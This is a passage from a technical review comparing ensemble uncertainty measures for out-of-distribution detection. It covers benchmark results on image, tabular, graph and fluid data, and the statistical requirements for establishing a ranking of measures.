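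How much disagreement rises also depends on the type of ensemble. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* tested several types on tabular data shifted towards the tails of the distribution. Deep ensembles had the highest epistemic uncertainty on the census dataset Adult, but BatchEnsemble had the highest on records of breast tumours. On Phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, epistemic uncertainty rose most with BatchEnsemble but was highest with dropout. The CIFAR-10 experiments, in which BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical, are therefore a poor guide to how the method responds to tabular shifts.

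### Two attacks with opposite effects

Schweighofer and colleagues used two adversarial attacks, each of which could change a pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Total uncertainty and the average member entropy detected the one-step attack best. That attack raised the targeted member's entropy and raised the entropy of the mean prediction even more. The epistemic measures detected the multi-step attack best, which lowered the targeted member's entropy but slightly raised that of the mean prediction.

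An example with ten members and two classes shows how the second attack can favour MI. Suppose every member gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, so that total uncertainty is 0.20 nats and MI is zero. The attack lowers one member's probability to 0.01. The average member entropy falls from 0.20 to 0.18, while MI rises to 0.23 and total uncertainty to 0.41. A clean image for which all ten members give the correct class 0.85 has a total uncertainty of 0.42 and an MI of zero, so only MI ranks the attacked image as more uncertain.

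Choosing clean images that the attacked member classifies correctly probably helped total uncertainty in both experiments, because such images tend to have low entropy. The epistemic measures still beat total uncertainty on the multi-step attack.

Schweighofer and colleagues also tried flagging inputs with low uncertainty instead of high. The attacked member's entropy then became the best score for detecting the multi-step attack. They point out that this is not a defence, because it requires knowing in advance that the attack makes the member more confident. An attacker could also limit how much the entropy changes.

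### Comparisons of estimators on graphs and fluids

Two studies outside image classification compare several shifts, but they rank methods of estimating uncertainty rather than measures computed from one ensemble. In the first study, from 2024, Fuchsgruber and colleagues classified nodes in graphs where connected nodes usually belong to the same class. Their method combines three energy scores. One uses a node's own features, another averages the logits of neighbouring nodes and then computes the energy, and the third computes each node's energy and then averages the energies.

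Whether a score is computed before or after averaging over neighbouring nodes determines which anomalies it detects. Suppose two neighbours have logits (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each has an energy of −4.02, so averaging their energies also gives −4.02. Averaging the logits first gives (2, 2) and an energy of −2.69, which indicates more uncertainty. Similarly, the entropy of an ensemble's mean prediction reflects disagreement between members that the average of their individual entropies does not capture.

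The combined score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the three energies. This is close to their maximum, so an anomaly that raises only one energy can still raise the score. The combined score separated ID and OOD nodes best on six of the seven kinds of shift and had the best average rank on every dataset. Fuchsgruber and colleagues report that competing methods worked well only on some shifts. These results support combining scores when the shift is unknown, but they don't support any particular measure of ensemble disagreement.

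In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that replace computationally intensive simulations of fluids at the molecular scale. They trained the networks on the swirls that form behind a cylinder in a flow. The three OOD datasets, in increasing order of intended severity, came from a distant part of the same flow, a steady flow between two plates (Couette flow), and random values with no physical meaning. The networks predict velocities instead of class probabilities, so entropy and MI over classes do not apply. The table gives AUROCs for the autoencoder, the part of the system that compresses and reconstructs the flow.

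| Method | Distant part of the flow | Couette flow | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deep ensemble, six members | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential network | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace | 0.485 | below 0.05 | 0.683 |

A shift's intended severity does not predict how well each method detects it. Dropout and the Laplace approximation did worst on Couette flow, although it was meant to be a stronger shift than the distant part of the original flow. The Laplace approximation assigned lower uncertainty to Couette flow than to the familiar data almost every time. Couette flow is simple and orderly, so low uncertainty may be appropriate if the network predicts it well.

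The methods still rank in nearly the same order in all three columns. Changing the system had a larger effect than changing the shift. When Ebert and colleagues added a second network to predict the flow over time, the deep ensemble's AUROCs fell to between 0.54 and 0.72, while the evidential network's rose to between 0.96 and 1.00. They attribute the ensemble's decline mainly to having trained all the second networks with the same autoencoder, so that most were paired with an autoencoder they had not been trained with. The Gaussian process stayed at 1.00, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen its settings partly for how well they separated the OOD data.

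### Do "near" and "far" predict the winner?

Paplhám and colleagues found that fourteen methods ranked similarly on near and far OOD data, which is the strongest evidence that distance matters little. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 for age estimation on APPA-REAL. With only fourteen methods, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.75 to 0.98 and 0.33 to 0.92. Still, this is good evidence that a method chosen for far OOD data will often be a good choice for near OOD data too.

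Even when methods rank the same on near and far OOD data, measures may not. Methods differ in the quality of their networks, and a better network can improve detection at any distance. Measures computed from the same members use the same networks, so only their formulas can change their order. In the following invented example, the methods keep the same order on near and far OOD data, but the better measure changes.

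| Method | Near: total | Near: MI | Far: total | Far: MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In direct comparisons of measures, the distance between the ID and OOD data sometimes makes little difference and sometimes changes which measure performs best. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the results for their measures were very similar across OOD datasets when the ID dataset was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. For CIFAR-10, the OOD datasets included CIFAR-100, which is near OOD, and SVHN, which is far. The results varied much more when the ID dataset was Tiny-ImageNet.

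In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ensembles trained on Fashion-MNIST, the generalized Hartley measure beat the entropy difference by 0.019 on SVHN but lost to it by 0.014 on CIFAR-10. The distinction between near and far OOD data cannot explain this reversal, because both datasets are far from pictures of clothing.

The change in entropy and disagreement describes the pattern better, provided we measure it against the normal variation among ID inputs. A small rise in disagreement can be a better signal than a larger rise in entropy if disagreement varies much less among ID inputs. Suppose each score is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation on ID and OOD inputs. If a shift raises average entropy from 0.30 to 0.60 nats and the standard deviation is 0.30, entropy has an AUROC of 0.76. If the shift raises average MI from 0.05 to 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.02,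 MI has an AUROC of 0.96.

This description is partly circular, because AUROC measures how far a score rises relative to its normal variation. Predicting the ranking requires information that does not already contain it. One candidate is the entropy of individual members, which can be computed without measuring disagreement. When this entropy falls on unfamiliar inputs, epistemic measures should rank higher, as they did in the tabular experiments and on the multi-step attack. When it rises strongly, total uncertainty should usually rank higher, as it did on most image datasets and on the one-step attack. The rule is less useful for moderate corruption, where entropy probably rises too but disagreement was still the better signal in deep ensembles.

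This rule does not give one best measure for each kind of shift, because how the members react also depends on how the ensemble is built. On the same moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, epistemic measures did best with deep ensembles, but with the Laplace approximation total uncertainty did better than every epistemic measure.

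## What would a benchmark have to show to establish a ranking?

To establish a ranking of uncertainty measures, a benchmark would have to compute all of them from the same ensemble members and repeat the comparison over many ensemble constructions, in-distribution datasets and shifts. The large public benchmarks compare whole detection methods, which usually differ in both the networks and the formula. Some smaller studies compute the measures from the same members and vary the construction and the shift, but none uses more than four in-distribution datasets.

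### What existing benchmarks hold fixed

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods on four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Twenty of these compute a score from a classifier after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues applied them all to the same classifiers, which separates the effect of the score from that of the network, as a comparison of measures should. But the main results include no deep ensembles or dropout, so they cannot rank measures of disagreement.

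A benchmark needs more than one ID dataset to establish a ranking, because the order of two methods can reverse from one dataset to another. KNN scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in the network's feature space, and ASH simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score. On near-OOD data, KNN beat ASH by 0.154 with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset but lost to it by 0.071 with ImageNet-1K.

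Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, came closer to a comparison of measures. They tested nineteen methods, eighteen of them on ImageNet with a shared ResNet-50 backbone. For each method that gives several predictions, they tried up to fourteen formulas for reducing them to one score and reported the best. This keeps an unsuitable formula from lowering a method's result, but the headline results don't show how the formulas rank. They mention that the best formulas for OOD detection were often not based on disagreement. They also list Uncertainty Baselines, a 2021 collection by Nado and colleagues, among the benchmarks that first showed uncertainty estimates to be unreliable under shift, but that finding doesn't establish which formula to use.

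The *probly* benchmark covers 23 methods. Hofman and colleagues scored each one with the epistemic uncertainty measure from the method's original paper, or with a substitute if that paper had none. They scored both deep ensembles and dropout with mutual information, but computed it from ten networks for deep ensembles and 100 forward passes for dropout.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Formula behind the main results |
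|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The trained classifier, for 20 methods | Method, four ID datasets, near and far OOD data | Each method's own |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | The backbone and the severity of corruption | Method, two ID datasets | The best of up to 14 |
| Hofman and colleagues | The backbone | Method, two ID datasets, near and far OOD data | The one from the original paper |
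| Wang and colleagues | The members | Six measures, six constructions, eight dataset pairings | All six |

Only the last row of the table describes a comparison that crosses measures with constructions and shifts. The comparisons by Schweighofer and colleagues and the test of three measures by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also do this, but with fewer constructions. No study compares all four of MI, EPKL, total uncertainty and the generalized Hartley measure.

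These benchmarks also differ in how they treat corrupted images. ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues used it as their OOD data, while Zhang and colleagues counted it as ID in their "full-spectrum" test. Anyone proposing a ranking therefore needs to state which changes count as OOD.

### Two formulas on the same ten networks

The table shows some of the *probly* results for ImageNet. The near-OOD figure is the average over two datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain objects from classes outside ImageNet-1K. The far-OOD figure is the average over iNaturalist and a set of textures.

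| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DDU (density of one network's features) | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Dropout, scored by MI | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ten heads on one backbone, scored by MI | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble, scored by MI | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper (same deep ensemble, scored by the credal entropy difference) | 0.800 | 0.828 |
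| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |

On ImageNet, DDU beats the single network by 0.019 on far-OOD data but loses by 0.096 on near-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, it wins on both. A benchmark with only far-OOD data would not have shown DDU's weakness on ImageNet.

The deep ensemble and the credal wrapper are the most useful rows for comparing measures. Hofman and colleagues reused the ensemble's ten trained networks for the wrapper, so their scores differ only because of the formula. The entropy difference beats MI by 0.017 on near-OOD data and 0.008 on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it leads by 0.017 and 0.024, respectively.

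A single network with temperature scaling also detects near-OOD data better than the deep ensemble's MI does. We can't tell whether these ten networks are poor detectors or MI is a poor way to score them, because the OOD results don't include the ensemble's total uncertainty. The ten ImageNet members may also have disagreed less because they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

### ID images inside OOD test sets

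Some images in OOD test sets belong to the ID classes. Zhang and colleagues left out the 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images mentioned earlier, and also 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. If such images stay in, correctly classifying them as ID lowers a detector's score.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to fix this problem for ImageNet. According to Hofman and colleagues, NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 OOD categories, and each image was checked individually for objects from the thousand ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also published cleaned samples from eleven older OOD datasets, 2,715 images in total.

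The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. If a share c of the supposed OOD images are really ID, then

measured AUROC = (1 − c)·A + c·B,

where A is the AUROC on the true OOD images and B is the AUROC on the mislabelled ones. If the mislabelled images look like ordinary ID images, B is 0.5. In a test set of 10,000 images, 1,203 mislabelled ones would then lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.85.

If two measures have the same AUROC on images mislabelled as OOD, contamination shrinks the gap between them without changing their order. But their AUROCs on these images can differ. For example, a street photograph with a truck among many other objects could raise a classifier's entropy without making the ensemble members disagree. Suppose MI has an AUROC of 0.90 on true OOD images and 0.50 on mislabelled ones, while total uncertainty has 0.89 and 0.65. Total uncertainty overtakes MI once more than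 about 6% of the OOD set is mislabelled.

Image processing can cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older datasets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because obvious artifacts made their images too easy to detect. A measure that ranks first on such data may be detecting the artifacts rather than the new content.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers apply every measure to every combination of construction, number of members, ID dataset and shift. Most of the computation goes into training, so adding a measure takes little more.

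The researchers should save each member's output for every test image. Logits are better than probabilities for this purpose, because software can round very small probabilities to zero. The logarithm of a probability follows directly from the logits:

ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

RMI and EPKL need these logarithms. For ten members, 45,000 images and 1,000 classes, the logits take up about 1.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Other researchers could use the saved logits to add a new measure years later without training anything.

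Researchers should use the same probability floor and the same temperature scaling for all measures, and choose both before they see the results. They should then repeat the calculation with a much lower floor and a much higher one. If EPKL leads at one floor and trails at another, they should treat these as two versions of EPKL and give each its own entry.

A benchmark has to vary the number of ensemble members separately from the method used to build the ensemble. In the study by Wang and colleagues, dropout had twice as many members as the deep ensembles, so a difference between the two could come from the extra members. With 20 independently trained networks, researchers can form four separate ensembles of five, two of ten or one of 20. BatchEnsemble needs a new training run for each size because its members train together.

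Three reference scores would show whether the winning measure is worth using:

- Total uncertainty shows whether measuring disagreement improves on the entropy of the same mean prediction.
- The entropy of a single network shows whether the ensemble was worth training.
- A feature-based detector shows whether any formula for combining predictions is competitive with a score that looks inside the network.

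A benchmark should include at least one feature-based detector, even if its network is trained differently, because users can choose one. Such detectors are sometimes hard to beat. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues obtained a far-OOD AUROC of 0.935 from one of them, DDU, which needs one network, and 0.928 from the MI of ten networks. On ImageNet, MI scored higher.

The computing time needed to add an ID dataset depends mainly on the dataset's size. Hofman and colleagues report about five GPU hours for a CIFAR-10 ensemble and 25 for an ImageNet ensemble. Three runs of a deep ensemble on each of 16 datasets like CIFAR-10 would take about 240 GPU hours, well below the roughly 1,500 hours their whole project used. Other constructions would add to this, but computing time alone does not explain why published comparisons stop at four ID datasets.

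### Paired differences and interactions

A benchmark should calculate the difference between two measures' AUROCs in each run, using the same members and images for both. Suppose MI has AUROCs of 0.840, 0.860 and 0.880 in three runs, and the squared-difference measure has 0.835, 0.856 and 0.874. MI leads by 0.005, 0.004 and 0.006, so its lead is small but very consistent. This consistency is hidden if each measure is summarized separately, because the average gap of 0.005 looks negligible next to each measure's standard deviation of about 0.02.

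An interaction means that the difference between two measures changes with the conditions. To calculate a measure-by-shift interaction, we subtract the difference under one shift from the difference under another. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10 as ID data, MI led the squared-difference measure by 0.017 on Fashion-MNIST and trailed it by 0.004 on SVHN. The interaction is 0.017 − (−0.004) = 0.021, larger than either lead.

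We can calculate a measure-by-construction interaction in the same way. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, MI led the squared-difference measure by 0.001 with deep ensembles and trailed it by 0.015 with dropout, which gives an interaction of 0.016. Because the two constructions had different numbers of members, this interaction does not isolate the effect of the construction.

An interaction matters most when it changes which measure ranks higher. If MI leads by 0.01 under one shift and by 0.05 under another, it is still the better choice for both. The clearest change of order in these experiments is between MI and the credal entropy difference. The AUROCs in the table are averages over all six constructions. The last column is calculated from the published totals of statistically significant wins and losses.

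| ID and OOD data | MI | Entropy difference | Significant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip, SeaShip-O | 0.869 | 0.852 | MI with 6 of 6 constructions |
| SeaShip, SeaShip-C | 0.825 | 0.793 | MI with 6 of 6 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.766 | 0.780 | Entropy difference with 5 of 6 |
| CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 0.864 | 0.874 | Entropy difference with 6 of 6 |

The order here depends on the ID dataset and hardly at all on the construction. The *probly* result on CIFAR-10, from another team's deep ensemble, agrees with the last two rows. The ship and CIFAR-10 images differ in size, number of classes and much else, so the cause is unknown. A benchmark with many ID datasets could vary these properties separately, for example by training on subsets of the same dataset with five, ten and fifty classes.

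### How precise is one AUROC?

A measured AUROC depends partly on which images are in the test set. To estimate the resulting error, we first calculate the share of ID images that each OOD image outranks. In the six-image example from the first section, the three OOD images outrank two, two and three of the three ID images, so the shares are ⅔, ⅔ and 1. Their average, 7/9, is the AUROC. We then calculate the share of OOD images that outrank each ID image. These shares are 1, 1 and ⅓, and their average is also 7/9.

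If V_ood and V_id are the variances of these two sets of shares, then for large test sets

standard error ≈ √(V_ood/n_ood + V_id/n_id),

where n_ood and n_id are the numbers of images. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published an approximation in 1982 that gives the variances from the AUROC alone. For an AUROC A, they are 2A²/(1 + A) − A² and A/(2 − A) − A². With A = 0.86, this gives 0.056 and 0.015. For 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, the standard error is √(0.071/10,000), or about 0.0027.

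If two measures each had this standard error independently, the standard error of their difference would be 0.0038. But measures computed from the same members and images tend to have correlated errors, which largely cancel in the difference. With a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.0027·√(2(1 − ρ)).

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | A lead of 0.004 in standard errors |
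|---|---|---|
| Separate test images | 0.0038 | 1.1 |
| Same images, correlation 0.90 | 0.0012 | 3.4 |
| Same images, correlation 0.95 | 0.0008 | 4.8 |

The correlations in the table are invented, but researchers can calculate the real ones from the saved scores. They can also repeatedly resample the test images with replacement and recompute both AUROCs each time. Both methods have to use the same images for the two measures.

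The spread across training runs leaves out some of the error in an AUROC, because repeated runs usually reuse the same OOD images. The texture dataset in the *probly* benchmark has 1,880 test images. With 1,880 ID and 1,880 OOD images, an AUROC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.007. The published standard deviations across runs are only 0.001 to 0.002 for the deep ensemble and the credal wrapper. Retraining would therefore give similar results on these images, but different textures could change the results more.

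### How many independent tests are there?

A very precise result on one dataset pairing is still only one result when the question is which measure works better in general. The Nemenyi test is a common way to compare several measures over several datasets. It ranks the measures within each dataset and averages each measure's ranks. Two measures differ significantly at the 5% level if their average ranks are further apart than

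q·√(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where k is the number of measures, N is the number of independent datasets, and q is a constant that depends on k. For five measures, q is 2.728. With 16 pairings, the required gap is 1.53 ranks.

Sixteen pairings often come from four ID datasets with four OOD datasets each, as in the study by Schweighofer and colleagues. The four results for one ID dataset share the same networks and ID images. If those networks give unusually high MI on the ID images, MI does badly in all four pairings. In the worst case, the study has only four independent tests, and the required gap rises to 3.05 ranks. The largest possible gap is 4, between a measure that always comes first and one that always comes last. The effective number of independent tests is probably between four and 16. Detecting an average gap of one rank would take 38 independent datasets.

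If one measure beats another on all four datasets in a benchmark, that is still weak evidence that it is better. If the two were equally good, the chance that a particular one would win all four tests by luck is 1/16, or about 6%, and the chance that either one would is 12.5%.

The results from Wang and colleagues show how much the count matters. The generalized Hartley measure led MI by an average of 0.022 over eight pairings. If the pairings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead would run from 0.005 to 0.038. But the eight pairings use only four ID datasets. When we average the two results for each ID dataset, the leads are 0.024 for SeaShip, 0.040 for CIFAR-10, 0.018 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.004 for SVHN. The interval then runs from −0.002 to 0.045, which includes zero even though the generalized Hartley measure led on all four datasets. Both intervals also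 assume that the datasets are a random sample from a larger population, which is doubtful for popular benchmarks.

The significance tests by Wang and colleagues compare ten training runs, so they show whether a lead would recur with new networks on the same data, but not whether it would recur on other data. The researchers also ran 1,440 tests, one for each combination of 30 ordered pairs of measures, six constructions and eight pairings. If all the measures were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce about 72 significant results by chance. Wins with all six constructions are therefore much more convincing than a single isolated win.

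Another weakness of average ranks is that they depend on which other measures are in the comparison. Suppose MI beats total uncertainty in nine of 16 independent pairings and loses in seven, about what we would expect from tossing a coin. Now add RMI, EPKL and EPJS, all three of which always rank just below MI. Total uncertainty then ranks fifth whenever it loses to MI, but MI still ranks second whenever it loses to total uncertainty. The average ranks are 1.44 for MI and 3.25 for total uncertainty. The gap of 1.81 exceeds the required 1.53, so the test reports a significant difference. Comparing the two measures directly, with a correction for the number of pairs, avoids this error.

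Ranks also ignore the size of the differences, so a lead of 0.001 in AUROC counts as much as a lead of 0.1. A benchmark should therefore report the paired differences in AUROC even if it also reports ranks.

### Why more seeds do not replace more datasets

A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. More seeds reduce the random error of the result on each dataset, but they do not reduce the variation between datasets. Suppose that the lead of one measure over another varies between datasets with a standard deviation of τ, and between runs on the same dataset with a standard deviation of σ. With D independent datasets and R runs on each, the standard error of the average lead is

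√(τ²/D + σ²/(DR)).

The next table uses τ = 0.02 and an assumed σ of 0.005. The value of τ is about the spread of the generalized Hartley measure's lead over MI across the eight pairings.

| Datasets | Runs on each | Ensembles to train | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.0103 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.0101 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.0100 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.0052 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.0050 |

Sixteen datasets with one run each give about half the error of four datasets with 100 runs each, with one twenty-fifth as many training runs. We still need a few repeated runs to separate σ from τ and to check whether a reversal on one dataset came from chance variation in training.

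Results in this field often differ greatly between datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues ran thirteen uncertainty tasks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For nine of them, the rankings of methods on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Rankings of measures on fixed members may be more stable than these rankings of methods, but no published study includes enough in-distribution datasets to tell.

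### Choosing on some shifts, testing on others

A measure that wins a comparison usually looks better than it is, because luck helped it win. Suppose five measures are equally good, and each one's average AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the five averages will exceed the true value by 0.012 on average. With fourteen measures, the expected excess is 0.017. Measures computed from the same ensemble members have less independent errors, which reduces the excess. A benchmark can avoid this bias by choosing the measure on one set of shifts and reporting its AUROC on others.

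A method's ranking can depend on the severity of the corruptions used in the test. The Mahalanobis method, which scores an image by the distance of its features from those of the known classes, was the best OOD detector in the main ImageNet test by Mucsányi and colleagues, which used corruptions of severity two. It was also the only method they had trained specifically to detect corruptions of that severity, and its advantage disappeared at severity three.

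In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the OOD training data also appeared in the OOD test data, which turned detection into ordinary classification. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues separated the classes used for training, tuning and testing in version 1.5. For CIFAR-10, for example, they set aside 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for tuning detectors and included the remaining ones in the near-OOD test. Because the tuning and test photographs still come from the same collection, this part of the test does not show how a tuned detector handles an unrelated shift.

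Researchers could test a choice of measure by leaving out one ID dataset at a time, together with all its OOD counterparts. They would pick the best measure on the remaining datasets and record how much better or worse it does than total uncertainty on the one left out. Averaged over all the ID datasets, this difference estimates how much a user with a new dataset would gain by using the measure that did best on the benchmark instead of total uncertainty. Researchers could also leave out a whole kind of shift, such as corruption, to see whether a measure chosen on new classes also works on corrupted inputs.

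### What each conclusion would require

To show that one measure is best on average, researchers first have to state which ID datasets, ensembles and shifts the claim covers, and how much weight each kind of shift gets. For example, the claim might cover ten-member deep ensembles for photographs with at most 100 classes, where half of the OOD images contain new classes and half are corrupted. The benchmark's datasets should represent that population. The confidence interval for the winner's average lead over each rival should then be entirely above zero, on data not used to choose the winner. The result would still apply only to detection, because good detection is weak evidence that a measure estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

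A measure that leads on average may still trail on the next dataset. A prediction interval estimates the range for one new dataset, so it is wider than a confidence interval for the average. Based on the generalized Hartley measure's leads over MI on the four ID datasets, the 95% prediction interval for its lead on a new one runs from −0.03 to 0.08. A user who switches from MI could gain a lot or lose something, and four datasets are too few to say with much confidence which is more likely.

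To establish that **different measures win under different conditions**, a benchmark must show that the ranking changes between conditions and that the same change recurs on new datasets. Researchers must also define the conditions without using the AUROCs, or they could invent a condition to explain any result. One candidate is the rule from the previous section, which is to use an epistemic measure when the members' own entropy falls on unfamiliar inputs and total uncertainty when it rises strongly. To test it, researchers would write down the predicted winner for each new pairing before computing the AUROCs. The rule should be right more often than always predicting the same measure. If total uncertainty wins 12 of 16 pairings, always predicting it is right 12 times, so the rule would have to be right more than 12 times.

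A conditional ranking is useful only if the user can tell whether its condition holds. A hospital may know that it will buy a new scanner and can collect images from it in advance. Someone who runs a public website may not know what people will upload, and so needs a measure that performs well on average across many shifts.

A statistically insignificant difference does not show that two measures are equally good. The interval from −0.002 to 0.045 includes zero, but it also includes differences that would matter to most users. To show that the measures are practically equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the differences between datasets have a standard deviation of 0.02, this takes at least 13 independent datasets, even if the observed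 average difference is zero.

The average could also hide large differences that cancel. If MI led by 0.04 on half of the datasets and trailed by 0.04 on the other half, its average lead would be zero, but the choice of measure would matter on every dataset. Equivalence therefore also requires small differences on the individual datasets. It is most plausible for MI, EPKL and EPJS when the members' predictions are close together. In that case, users could choose the measure that takes the least compute and is least sensitive to the probability floor.

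### What refutes a universal claim

A benchmark cannot prove that one measure is better for every ensemble and every shift, even with thousands of wins, but a single reproducible reversal would disprove it. Both measures have to be computed on the same ensemble members, and the reversal has to persist when researchers train new networks and draw new test images from the same sources. They also have to rule out mislabelled images, ties and the probability floor as causes. New runs are essential if the reversal was found among hundreds of comparisons, since some will occur by chance.

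The results for MI and the credal entropy difference nearly meet these conditions. MI won on both SeaShip pairings with all six constructions, and the entropy difference won on CIFAR-10 with almost all of them. Unless an artifact explains one of these results, neither measure is better for every ID dataset.

A single confirmed counterexample would show that MI is not always better than the squared-difference measure, even if other experiments found no such case. Wang and colleagues found that the squared-difference measure beat MI with dropout on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found the opposite on the same pair of datasets with differently trained networks. Both results can be correct, so the first is a counterexample if someone reproduces it with the original training settings. MI could still be better on average, because one such result has little effect on an average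 over many datasets.
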